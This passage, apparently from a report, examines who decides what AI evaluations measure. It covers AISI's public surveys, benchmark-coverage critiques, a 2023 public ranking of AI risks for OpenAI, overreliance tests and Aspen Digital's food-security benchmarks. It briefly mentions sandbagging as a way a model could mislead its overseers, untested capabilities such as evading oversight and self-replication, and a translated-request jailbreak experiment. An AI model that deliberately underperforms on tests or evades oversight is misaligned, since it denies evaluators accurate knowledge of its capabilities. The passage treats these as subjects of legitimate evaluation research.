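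The Frontier AI Taskforce did not explain what a social evaluation would measure, or whether members of the public would help choose one. In February 2024 the institute appointed a neuroscientist, Chris Summerfield, to lead its work on societal impacts (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The Trends Report covers that work at length but does not credit any of it to the secondment, so it is unclear whether the secondment changed what AISI measured.

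By 2025 AISI was studying a topic close to the loss of human connection, which concerns the public more than it concerns experts. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. AISI researchers also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. When the service broke down, people posted far more than usual, in one case over 30 times as often. Many described anxiety, restlessness or trouble sleeping. These people cared enough about the service to join a forum, so their reactions don't show how a typical user would feel.

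AISI's work on political influence also combines surveys with experiments. In one set of studies, people gave their views on political issues before and after talking to a model. Larger models were more persuasive, and training a model specifically to persuade had an even bigger effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A separate survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters found that 32% of chatbot users had asked AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. AISI then compared people who researched political issues using AI with people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true information and less misinformation, to almost the same extent. A survey of people's worries can't measure such effects. AISI acknowledges that other studies have found worse effects.

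AISI can use these surveys to estimate how many people a risk might reach. They cover what people do and believe, but not what people think AISI should test next. The 2024 study *Should AI systems behave like people?* comes closer, because it examined whether people want AI to be more human-like. RealityTest, a benchmark AISI introduced in June 2026, tests whether AI systems admit to being AI, using questions based on how real users ask. Users therefore influence the wording of the test, but experts decide that honesty about identity is worth testing.

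AISI can learn about public concerns without a poll. It justifies its work on emotional dependence partly by citing recent, well-publicised cases of harm, though learning about concerns this way favours harms that make the news.

### What expert-made tests leave out

Other experts have found large gaps in what the field measures. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to see how well they cover the risks in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that evaluators should consider. The researchers used an AI model to sort the questions, after checking its judgements against human experts' labels for 597 of them.

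Three capabilities had no questions at all: evading human oversight, self-replication and automated AI research. Only 17 questions covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 covered cyberattacks. By contrast, an average of 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, a model's habit of stating false information as fact. (A question could count towards several categories.)

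Even that coverage is more limited than it appears. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, and any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. This is a poor measure of the concern that both groups in Pew's survey shared most strongly, that people will get inaccurate information from AI. Asking a chatbot about a medicine over several messages is very different from giving a model a multiple-choice exam.

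AISI's experts have a good reply to the three zeros in Prandi and colleagues' count. RepliBench tests self-replication, the autonomy evaluations include simplified AI research, and the work on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) addresses one way a model could mislead its overseers. The choice of benchmarks also affected the count. Prandi and colleagues reviewed developers' documents and found that OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio's tests, but the six benchmarks they analysed don't include them. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential testing, but argue that secret tests do nothing for public accountability.

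They are right about accountability, but their count doesn't show that nobody tests for dangerous capabilities or that lay people would have chosen better. The gaps are in subjects that specialists worry about, while the public and experts largely agree on the best-covered subjects, inaccuracy and bias.

Commercial interests are harder to defend as a basis for choosing what to measure. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing models in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks from 139 model releases, and none of the benchmarks addresses bias, potential harms or safety. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created. Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) appeared in only one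 developer's announcements, so a buyer often can't compare one company's claims with another's.

Technical knowledge didn't guarantee good questions either. Specialists wrote the difficult questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the developers' mentions of the benchmark came after that estimate.

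Developers can reply that announcements are advertisements and that safety results belong in model cards, the longer documents that companies publish about their models. Baack and colleagues left out model cards because they wanted to study what companies tell the general public, so "none" is a finding about publicity rather than testing. But publicity matters if most people never read a model card.

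Supporters of AISI can cite the study as an argument for independent experts, since an institute with no model to sell has less reason to prefer flattering tests. But AISI still depends on companies for access, and its independence is of limited use to the public if it doesn't say what it found. In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI had declined to say which models it had tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had just questioned how effective AISI and model evaluations were. AISI has since become more open, and several of its 2026 posts name the model and the company.

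The third criticism is about harms that insiders overlook. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, starts from evidence that automated red teaming finds more weaknesses than human red teaming, and more cheaply. He accepts that automation is better than people at searching a fixed list of harms, but it can't identify harms missing from the list. To find those, he argues, evaluators need people who know the places where others, but not the developers, will use the system.

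Gaikwad borrows the pattern from older fields, where tests were sound for what they covered but missed serious problems outside it. Academic cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics that protected systems such as bank cash machines, but a 1993 survey found that almost all cash-machine fraud exploited faulty installation or human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated blood-oxygen monitors mostly on people with light skin, and the devices later turned out to miss dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

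He also ran a small experiment in which he translated harmful requests from a standard English benchmark into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and gave them to an open model from Meta. After he excluded the copyright questions, the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the other languages. Another AI model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The 375 requests were the same 75 translated into five languages, so they provide less evidence than 375 different requests would.

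More importantly, the experiment found known harms in new languages, not the new kinds of harm that Gaikwad says outsiders are needed to find. It also used an automated process that any expert could copy. AISI's experts already knew that attackers might switch to a language that a safety filter doesn't handle, and RealityTest covers five languages. Experts can also add to their lists when people report problems after release. Gaikwad agrees that this helps, but notes that the main databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so they may never include a harm that only Yoruba speakers discuss.

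The experts' best reply is that many of Gaikwad's outsiders were experts too. The people who found new ways to break cryptographic systems were researchers from other technical backgrounds. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark he praises, draws on questions from 155 African domain experts. He contrasts automated search with evaluators from different settings, and doesn't compare professionals with the lay public. AISI could accept his whole argument and just hire a wider range of specialists. A Yoruba-speaking nurse would know things about local patients that AISI's staff probably don't, but a Yoruba-speaking market trader might too, and none of these studies tested which of them would notice more.

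## The 2023 public ranking of AI risks for OpenAI

In June 2023, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang's nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,000 Americans to rank their concerns about AI so that researchers could build evaluations for the top-ranked ones. AISI's specialists chose the threats themselves, whereas these organisers planned to look for tests after collecting the public's concerns.

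The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) calls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a "committed audience". OpenAI agreed to meet some of the participants, consider the results and respond to them, but it didn't agree to build anything.

### Why ask the public about evaluations?

Siddarth explained the choice in OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded conversation with Huang and Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at the company. The organisers had looked at every stage of developing a model, from its training data to its terms of service, for a decision that the public could influence. They chose evaluations because people need to know what a model does before they can sensibly decide how it should behave. Ahmad said she had at first doubted whether this was the right thing to ask about, but came to like it because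 AI companies can act on the answers.

Evaluations also don't require people to agree on which risks to test for. If one person worries about manipulation and another about bias, researchers can build a test for each. Disagreement is harder to accommodate when running the tests, because an evaluator with four days before a release can't run them all. Huang hoped that a ranked list would help direct resources to the most important tests.

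*Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), an article for OpenAI's forum, quotes Huang as saying that experts "know what's plausible to evaluate on" while the public are worried about specific things. The organisers therefore asked participants about risks, rather than expecting them to design tests, and mapped the likely answers to tests that someone could build. Huang admitted that nobody could say exactly how much weight the public's worries should get.

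### How the vote worked

Participants repeatedly chose between two endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public, which began "I want to make sure...". They could also write their own endings for later participants to vote on. The final pool contained 136 endings. The organisers wrote 92 as "seeds", such as "The language model does not pretend to be human", and participants wrote the other 44. The sample matched the US census on age, gender, income and region.

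In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) named this kind of poll after Wikipedia because respondents write part of it. They wanted to combine the strengths of surveys and interviews. Answers to a survey with fixed options are easy to count, but the survey can miss what people would have said unprompted. In one experiment they cite, almost everyone who saw five prepared answers about what matters in a job picked one of the five, but nearly 60% of people who answered freely said something else. An interviewer would hear those other answers but couldn't tell how many people agreed with them.

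New York City used a wiki survey in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city. A participant submitted the winning idea, which was to ban fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, in the watershed that supplies the city's drinking water. City officials told Salganik and Levy that they would have said "protect the watershed" without mentioning fracking.

Choosing between two risks at a time also forces people to set priorities, which Pew's ratings did not do. This helps an evaluator who has time for only three tests.

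### What a score of 67 means

The top statement in the OpenAI poll had a "priority score" of 67. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the score as the ratio of a statement's wins to its losses, but the published numbers don't look like ratios. Suppose participants saw a statement about scams 98 times, preferred it 66 times and rejected it 32 times. The ratio of wins to losses is about 2. According to Salganik and Levy, the survey website instead adds one win and one loss to the tally and works out the percentage of wins:

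score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

The statement about scams scores 67 out of 100. The score estimates how often a statement would beat another chosen at random, so a statement that wins half the time scores 50.

The extra win and loss prevent a new statement from scoring 0 or 100 after one vote, but they can't make up for missing data. A statement that had won its only vote would also score 67 (2 out of 3). The organisers' report gives no vote totals or margins of error, so it's hard to tell how reliable the ranking is.

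Participants in New York's survey gave about 22 responses each. If the 1,000 Americans did the same, each statement came up roughly 325 times, and its score has a margin of error of about five points either way. The top five scores ranged from 63 to 67, so their order could easily be due to chance. The gap between them and the bottom score of 20 is too large for chance to explain.

Salganik and Levy themselves point out two other weaknesses in the website's formula. Someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once, so even a representative sample of people can produce an unrepresentative set of votes. A win over a popular statement also counts no more than a win over an unpopular one. Salganik and Levy built a slower statistical model that fixes both problems. Its scores agreed closely with the website's in their two case studies, which suggests that the weaknesses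 usually have little effect on the scores.

### What came top and bottom

Participants wrote the five highest-ranked statements. The first was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". The next four were about having enough regulation to make AI good for society (66), having controls such as fact-checking and hate speech detection (64), using AI to help people and not hurt them (64), and preventing subversive uses, with developers being open about what each part of the AI does (63).

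*AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the survey platform, concludes that the public expanded an expert agenda rather than just approving it. Participants' ideas also did well in Salganik and Levy's case studies, taking eight of the top ten places in New York and seven of the top ten in an international survey about education. Their average score was lower than that of the seed ideas, but there were far more of them and their popularity varied more.

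Participants wrote only a third of the statements in the OpenAI ranking, but theirs took all five top places. If it made no difference who wrote a statement, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330. Something about their statements appealed to voters, possibly their breadth. A person who fears scams and a person who fears hate speech can both vote for using AI to help people, but only the first has a strong reason to vote for a statement about scams. An evaluator could work on fact-checking and overreliance, but "Help (not hurt) people" adds nothing to an evaluation agenda.

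Wording mattered here, as it did in Moreira and colleagues' ranking. Making sure that AI isn't "used to spread misinformation" came eighth, while making sure it isn't "used for disinformation" came 35th. Disinformation is spread deliberately, but an evaluator might well use the same test for both.

A call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" ranked last. A demand to regulate AI models like nuclear weapons also scored low, at 35, so the participants wanted regulation but not any amount of it. Two statements tied at 37. One was about people getting too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners. The other, as printed, was "The language model does just repeat what the person using it will agree with", which seems to be missing the word "not". If voters saw it as printed, its low score means they dislike flattering chatbots, which is the opposite of what its place in the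 ranking suggests.

### Concerns beyond the reach of a model test

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, ranked the categories by average score, and suggested ways to assess each one.

| Place | Category | Statements | Suggested assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight (human monitoring and control) | 5 | Review of companies' internal policies |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Tests of how explainable models are; studies of what users think AI tools do |
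| 3 | Governance | 32 | Review of companies' internal policies |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Tests of how far a model can help with harmful uses |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Tests of accuracy, reliability and false statements |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Tests for power-seeking and similar behaviour |
| 7 | Ecosystem (the AI industry's structure) | 6 | Economic studies |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Tests for bias; checks on the variety of the data |
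| 9 | Social and economic | 21 | Social science on inequality and the environment; tests for political bias |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Checks on training data, discrimination and company policies |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Tests for toxicity, persuasion and privacy violations; user studies |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Tests for overreliance; long-term studies |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Quality-of-life surveys; mental health studies |
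| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 | Accessibility audits; research on users |
| 15 | Non-interference (fear of heavy-handed rules) | 3 | Studies of the effects of regulation |

The counts add up to 166, presumably because some statements belong to more than one category.

The organisers wanted to find risks to build evaluations for, but they concluded that the top concerns mostly went beyond what evaluations can cover. For example, testing a model doesn't show whether the company gives outside researchers access or who takes responsibility when something goes wrong. The suggestions for nine of the 15 categories include model tests, but tests alone look sufficient for only about four (misuse, performance, advanced AI, and diversity).

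The design of the poll probably pushed governance up the ranking. Its wording, "I want to make sure", invites people to name a safeguard, whereas "I'm worried that" would have invited them to name a harm. Broad statements also have the advantage described above, since good regulation might deal with scams, hate speech and much else at once. The poll is therefore weak evidence for the organisers' claim that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. People probably do want regulation, though, since Pew's respondents, who answered a different sort of question, also worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much.

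Some of the governance statements don't name a harm to test for, but they are still useful to evaluators because they are about when to test. Having a plan to understand the harms of AI tools after release ranked 22nd, and assessing models both before and after release ranked 33rd.

Evaluators can also measure how well users understand chatbots. One man who met OpenAI after the poll had thought he could teach a chatbot lasting traits by talking to it, and found out that chatbots generally don't learn directly from their conversations. Evaluators could quiz a few hundred users on points like this, then see whether clearer explanations in the product improve their answers.

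Misuse ranked highest among the specific risks. Tests for it are comparatively easy to build, and it was also one of the areas the UK government had picked for testing. "Advanced AI", which includes fears of AI taking over or developing a survival instinct, came sixth overall but third among the specific risks, so the participants did not dismiss it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts put dangerous capabilities among the likely sources of the most severe harms over the next five years, though they were estimating severity rather than choosing priorities as the public did. The accounts clerk's worry about her job falls under "social and economic", which came ninth.

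### The statements that nobody could vote on

The organisers' judgement shaped the ranking before anybody voted. They wrote two-thirds of the statements and designed them to lead to evaluations. Some of their statements named a kind of harm, some were about which people AI affects, and some were about who should measure the risks, how often, and whether the public should see the results. This design made the answers easier to use, but it also meant that people mostly voted on concerns the organisers had already thought of and knew how to handle.

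The organisers also removed statements under rules they set in advance. Few people would object to deleting duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant remarks or hateful comments. But they also deleted statements they couldn't act on, and their example is "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

There are good practical reasons for this rule. The organisers wanted to know which evaluations to build, and no test result would satisfy someone who wants no AI at all. Participants had heard that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies, so asking them to vote on a ban might have given them false hope, since OpenAI was very unlikely to shut down because of a poll. Siddarth argues that anyone seeking public input should start from a specific decision. If the decision is which tests to build, some opinions will not be relevant to it. People who oppose AI altogether can still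 campaign and vote. The organisers also published the rule with an example, so critics can examine it.

The main argument against the rule is that it excluded a statement the organisers and OpenAI "could not act on", even though the public and its government could. A government could restrict AI development if enough voters wanted it to. Because the statement never entered the vote, nobody knows whether it would have scored 15 or 70. A score of 70 would have been the most important result of the exercise, because OpenAI would have learned that people wanted something better testing couldn't give them.

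The organisers also seem to have applied the rule unevenly. They kept the statement about "sufficient regulations", which came second, although neither an evaluator nor a company can install them. They also kept the calls to let AI run wild and to regulate it like nuclear weapons. Voters could therefore reject the most permissive view but couldn't consider a ban, the most restrictive one. A ban might well have lost anyway, since most of Mun and colleagues' participants wanted developers to go ahead, though they were a different group answering a different question.

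Removing many statements is normal in a wiki survey. New York's officials used 244 of the 464 ideas participants submitted, leaving out those they considered inappropriate or repetitive. Salganik and Levy report those numbers, but the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't say how many statements it removed. It could have counted and published the removed statements, or left them in the vote with a note that they fell outside the scope of evaluations.

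The filter is reasonable if the ranking only guides which tests to build, but it is much harder to defend when the organisers draw conclusions about what "people want" from AI in general, as they do in several of their findings. Huang anticipated part of this problem. In the OpenAI conversation, she said that turning public input into recommendations requires interpretation that some people might not trust, and that she addressed this by publishing as much as possible.

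### Overreliance, from a worry to a test

The top-ranked statement was about both overreliance and understanding how AI works, and a voter might have cared about only one of them. "Cognitive impact", the category for which the organisers suggested tests of overreliance, ranked only 12th. The poll alone is weak evidence that overreliance worried people more than anything else.

For the meeting with OpenAI, the organisers picked six participants from the first volunteers, after short conversations to check that they were serious. One woman, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to GPS, which had stopped people from memorising routes. She worried that people would lose the ability to think critically, and said, "I see myself falling into that same trap." Another participant feared that governments and other people would rely on AI until nobody had control over their own life, even if the AI's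 decisions were better. The participants could describe what relying on a chatbot was like, although six volunteers can't represent a country.

Based on these conversations, the organisers defined overreliance as people taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's output uncritically, and neglecting other sources of information. They said this could lead to bad decisions, the spread of false information, loss of skills, and confusion about who is responsible.

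They recommended measuring how often people accept misinformation from a model compared with the same misinformation from a person. For example, an evaluator could show 400 people the same 20 answers about medicines, four of them false, and tell half that a chatbot wrote them and the other half that a pharmacist did. Comparing how many false answers each group accepts would show whether people trust the chatbot more than they trust a professional. The comparison wouldn't show whether people are losing skills, which the organisers said would take long-term studies to measure. It also wouldn't address the worry about governments, because that participant feared losing control even to an AI that makes no mistakes.

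OpenAI replied that it had discussed overreliance in the GPT-4 system card, which describes the model's risks, and that it agreed on the need for "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation" of the issue. It mentioned some early work on AI literacy but didn't name a test it would build or give a date. The organisers had led people to expect more. The Collective Intelligence Project promises on *Alignment Assemblies*, a web page about its public processes, that the outcomes "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria".

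### Tests of reliance in 2025 and 2026

Two years later, researchers were still working out how to measure overreliance on chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or handing a task to the system when one shouldn't. It distinguishes this from overdependence, a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. The woman who talked about GPS was mostly describing overdependence.

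In older experiments, people answered a question, saw a computer's advice and answered again. If someone guesses that two towns are 100 kilometres apart, sees the computer's estimate of 140 and changes her answer to 130, she has moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice. Whether she relied on it too much depends on the real distance.

This method works badly for chatbots. Someone who writes a job application with a chatbot over ten messages never makes one clear decision to accept or reject its advice, and there is no correct application to compare the result with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing people's drafts with their final versions, planting errors to see who notices, recording whether people check sources, and following up days or weeks later to find out whether they achieved what they wanted. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational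 Language Models* (2026) adds that a single benchmark is hard to build because people use chatbots for everything from planning trips to programming, and designing a separate measure of success for each use is impractical.

Other researchers have measured a narrower part of the problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a model is confidently wrong by how often people rely on confident wording. People relied on such wording about 65% of the time, so if a model were confidently wrong in 15 of every 100 answers, they would rely on about ten of those 15. The average risk was nearly 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The calculation assumes that people trust confident wrong answers as readily as confident right ones, but it comes close to measuring the "uncritical acceptance"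 in the organisers' definition.

OpenAI also developed a test for emotional reliance. It checks whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 out of 1 and the October version scored 0.976. OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the first score doesn't describe ordinary conversations. The company estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened attachment. By the release of GPT-5.1 that November, OpenAI had made the test part of its pre-deployment safety review.

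More than 170 clinicians shaped this work by writing ideal replies, rating models' replies or advising on the approach. They reached the same verdict on a reply only 71–77% of the time. Some of their disagreement might be about values, such as how firmly a chatbot should push a lonely person towards other people, and lay people could have opinions about that too.

OpenAI's test for emotional reliance also differs from what the 2023 participants mainly talked about. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), a paper about a questionnaire, separates instrumental dependence (needing a model for tasks one could once do alone) from relational dependence (putting conversations with a model ahead of conversations with people). OpenAI's test covers relational dependence, but the participants described something like instrumental dependence.

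A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), covers both. It tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, checking, among other things, whether a model guides a student's reasoning or just does the assignment. Across all 809 measures, which cover much more than reliance, the models avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. Because the users are simulated, the benchmark can show that a model encourages dependence but not that anyone has become dependent.

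Archiwaranguprok and colleagues invite experts and affected communities to propose new measures. Proposers don't need to know how to build a benchmark, but they have to justify each proposal with empirical evidence or established knowledge of the field. A worry stated without such support, like the top-ranked statement of 2023, wouldn't be enough.

None of this shows that the 2023 ranking led to any of these tests. Ahmad, who spoke for OpenAI in the 2023 conversation, is one of Ibrahim's co-authors, but researchers had been studying people's reliance on machines since at least the 1990s. OpenAI also had its own reasons to examine attachment. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* reported in August 2024 that the company had seen early testers use language suggesting they were forming connections with the model. OpenAI credited the clinicians in its 2025 announcement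 and did not mention the ranking there or in the addendum.

The meeting with participants may still have influenced people at OpenAI in ways that are not publicly documented. But the ranking probably did not lead to the emotional reliance test, because the statement about getting too attached to chatbots finished in the bottom five. If OpenAI had strictly followed the public's ranking, it would probably have built that test late or not at all.

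## Aspen Digital's route from an opinion poll to benchmarks for food security

The organisers of the 2023 ranking asked people which AI risks to test for, and most of the top answers were risks that testing a model cannot measure. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute in the United States, gives the public a smaller role. Its project Community-Aligned AI Benchmarks uses an opinion poll to help pick a subject, and specialists in that subject then choose what a benchmark should measure. The first subject is hunger, so the project is about AI's possible benefits rather than its risks.

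### Why build a benchmark?

Aspen Digital wants to change what AI researchers work on. A high score on a popular benchmark makes it easier to publish a paper or win a grant, so researchers tend to work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. In *Reclaiming AI for Development*, Aspen Digital gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images. After it appeared in 2010, researchers built many models for recognising what is in a picture. Aspen Digital argues in *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) that a benchmark for a public goal would give researchers the same incentives to work on that goal, and would express it in terms AI developers already understand.

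Another reason is that researchers can use a benchmark while they are still building a model, whereas an impact assessment has to wait until the model is finished. Aspen Digital says other organisations already evaluate finished models and that it wants to work at the stage when developers are still setting their goals.

All of this depends on researchers choosing to use the new benchmark. Baack and colleagues' count of developers' announcements showed that many benchmarks are never widely adopted.

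### Four questions, applied to hunger and health

Aspen Digital took its candidate subjects from the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which all member states adopted in 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. It then used four questions to screen the goals. Hunger and health both rank high with the public, but only hunger passed all four.

| Question | Zero hunger | Good health and well-being |
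|---|---|---|
| How high does the public rank the goal? | First | Third |
| How far off track is it? | Among the furthest behind | Closer to its targets than most goals |
| Could AI help to put it back on track? | High opportunity | Low opportunity |
| How much AI work already exists? | 3.6% of 13,592 projects | About 25% |

The first answer comes from a poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, described in Ipsos' *Global public ranks ending hunger and poverty and ensuring healthy lives* (2021). Each person ranked eight goals, drawn at random from 16, by importance or priority today, according to Down To Earth's *Good health, reduction of poverty, hunger rated as today's top priorities*. Ending hunger came first in 20 countries and in the top three in another six, according to Ipsos' *Global opinion about UN Sustainable Development Goals*.

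Aspen Digital's choice to start with the public rather than experts may have affected the topic of its benchmarks. It cites a survey of 366 sustainability experts who also put hunger at the top. But in GlobeScan's *Sustainability experts point to climate action most urgent SDG* (2021), over 500 experts in 75 countries named the three goals that most urgently needed action, and climate action came first while hunger wasn't in the top four. "Most urgent" is slightly different from "most important", and hunger was second a year later (GlobeScan, 2022). Still, a project that started with GlobeScan's experts in 2021 could easily have produced climate benchmarks.

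For the second question, Aspen Digital used the UN's 2024 progress report. Hunger rose sharply between 2019 and 2021 and stayed high, affecting about 733 million people in 2023. Health was also behind schedule, but less so than most goals.

To answer the third question, Aspen Digital started with a review of published evidence that AI helps or hinders each part of each goal. It combined that evidence with the answer to the second question into an "opportunity score", which is high when a goal is off track and AI could plausibly help. Health therefore lost points a second time for being relatively on track, so its low score doesn't mean that AI is useless in medicine. Experts in a UN survey named health and education as the goals that AI was most likely to help within three years.

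Relying on published evidence also creates a problem for the fourth question, which is meant to find goals that AI researchers have neglected. Gender equality scored low on opportunity partly because there was less published evidence of AI helping with it. But neglected subjects usually have few published studies, so the third question can rule out the goals that the fourth is meant to find.

Hunger passed the fourth question easily. About 490 projects (3.6%) addressed it, compared with roughly 3,400 for health, though a project could count towards several goals. Aspen Digital quotes a review suggesting that one reason for the interest in health is that most projects adapt existing tools. A count of projects can't show whether they work, so health might have a quarter of the projects but few that help patients.

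Health dropped out because it was closer to its targets and researchers were already working on it. Those are sensible reasons for choosing where one more benchmark would add most, but poor ones for judging which problem matters more.

### From hunger to land rights

The four questions made up the first of the project's three steps, finding gaps in AI research. In the second step, experts in the chosen field work out which new capabilities would help most. In the third, they work with AI researchers to write requirements for a benchmark, including how to measure success. Aspen Digital wants both groups involved because each has its own specialised language and knowledge. It also planned a later contest in which developers would build datasets and metrics to meet the requirements, with both kinds of expert as judges.

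Aspen Digital's *Feeding the Future* (2026) reports the second step, a survey of people who work on food. Interviews and workshops with more than 35 practitioners and researchers came first. From July to September 2025, 115 participants then ranked six broad challenges, such as low farm yields, food transport and weak public institutions. Of these participants, 98 then chose between specific strategies for two of the challenges.

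Aspen Digital deliberately did not ask about AI in the workshops or the survey. "AI for good" projects often start with a tool and look for somewhere to apply it. Aspen Digital wanted to hear what practitioners needed before anyone's idea of what is easy or possible influenced their answers.

Aspen Digital's *Annex A* (2026) explains the scoring. A participant's top challenge received one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Participants also saw strategies four at a time, from a list of 53, and picked the most useful one for a given challenge. For getting food to people, the four might have been microcredit, cheaper transport, better land governance and a public awareness campaign. A strategy's score was how often participants chose it as a share of the times it appeared, with more weight for challenges they had ranked highly.

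Aspen Digital then weighted the answers by where participants worked, because a disproportionate number worked in North America, while most people who struggle to get enough food live elsewhere. An answer from someone working in the least developed group of regions counted almost ten times as much as one from the most developed group. The adjustment is reasonable, but it gives 24 participants about half of the total weight.

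Weak institutions and governance came first or second among the six challenges in every group of regions. The two strategies with the highest overall scores were also about governance:

1. Make land governance more inclusive by letting people take part in shaping policy and law.
2. Make governments more open about how they run food systems, and easier to hold to account.

The next three were about access to savings and loans, a larger share of earnings for small farmers, and cheaper finance that combines grants with loans. Better detection of financial fraud was among the five least popular strategies. Participants picked those five fewer than 50 times in more than 380 appearances, about half as often as they would have by choosing at random.

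This is the best argument for the second step. Most AI projects on food security deal with production, and a poll of the general public was unlikely to turn up other concerns. Practitioners know that growing food is only part of the problem. For example, a farmer without an official record of her right to her field may be unable to borrow against the land and may have little reason to improve soil she could lose.

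The exact order of the strategies is less reliable. If all 98 participants answered ten questions, each strategy appeared about 12 times for each challenge, or roughly three times per group of regions, so one or two different choices could have moved a strategy several places. The general theme is more reliable, because both governance strategies were in the top ten for three of the four groups. But Aspen Digital's next step depended on the exact order, because it used the strategy that ranked first.

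### Has anyone built a benchmark?

There is no public sign that the project has produced a benchmark for AI developers to adopt, or that the planned contest has taken place. In the summer of 2026, Aspen Digital's *Public Interest Technology* page listed reports, primers and events.

A working group of nearly 50 people, counting the organisers, is now responsible for the third step. Its members include AI researchers from universities and Meta, and specialists from the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and the International Land Coalition. According to Aspen Digital's *AI for Food Security Working Group* page, the group will focus in 2026 on AI capabilities that promote inclusive land governance, and its members "will help develop" benchmarks. According to the Aspen Institute's *AI for Food Security Working Group Nomination Form*, the group is to develop criteria for benchmarks, and each member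 contributes about ten hours between April and September. That is enough time to agree on requirements but probably not to build and validate a dataset. The group has not published its criteria.

In April 2026 Aspen Digital also held an online discussion of land governance, covering identity, finance, access to information and models of cooperation. The discussion was about the United States, which is odd because the survey had given less weight to answers from the richest regions.

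Land governance will be hard to turn into a score. Suppose the group collected 500 statements in which villagers describe the boundaries of their fields, in several languages, and had a model match them to entries in a land registry. Land officers and villagers could agree on the right answers. The benchmark would measure how well a model handles the paperwork, which might be useful to an honest registry with too few staff. But it wouldn't measure whether officials listen to the villagers, even though the practitioners had asked for processes in which people take part.

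Aspen Digital acknowledges this danger in its report on development. Many countries raised school enrolment to meet global targets, while more than half of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries couldn't read a simple text. To avoid this problem, Aspen Digital suggests clusters of benchmarks. A cluster for food might cover farm productivity, supply chains, climate resilience and nutrition, so that a developer couldn't do well by improving only one of them. A cluster would be harder to game than a single benchmark, but the project would have to build at least four benchmarks, and it hasn't published any yet.

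Other experts have moved faster on an easier task, building benchmarks such as AgriBench and AgXQA for AI models that advise farmers on pests, crops and prices. The task is easier because an agronomist can check answers about pests, for example. Shafaqna's *Rethinking how AI farm advisory tools are evaluated*, a summary of an event at the International Food Policy Research Institute, says that these efforts aim to use real farmers' questions. It also describes a service whose advice was sound but whose navigation buttons confused people, a problem that an accuracy score would not have revealed.

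The pull towards production is strong even inside the working group. Two of its members co-wrote *AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026), a feature from a Washington research centre. The feature introduces the promise of AI as anticipating crises, developing better crops and producing food.

### What the public did and didn't choose

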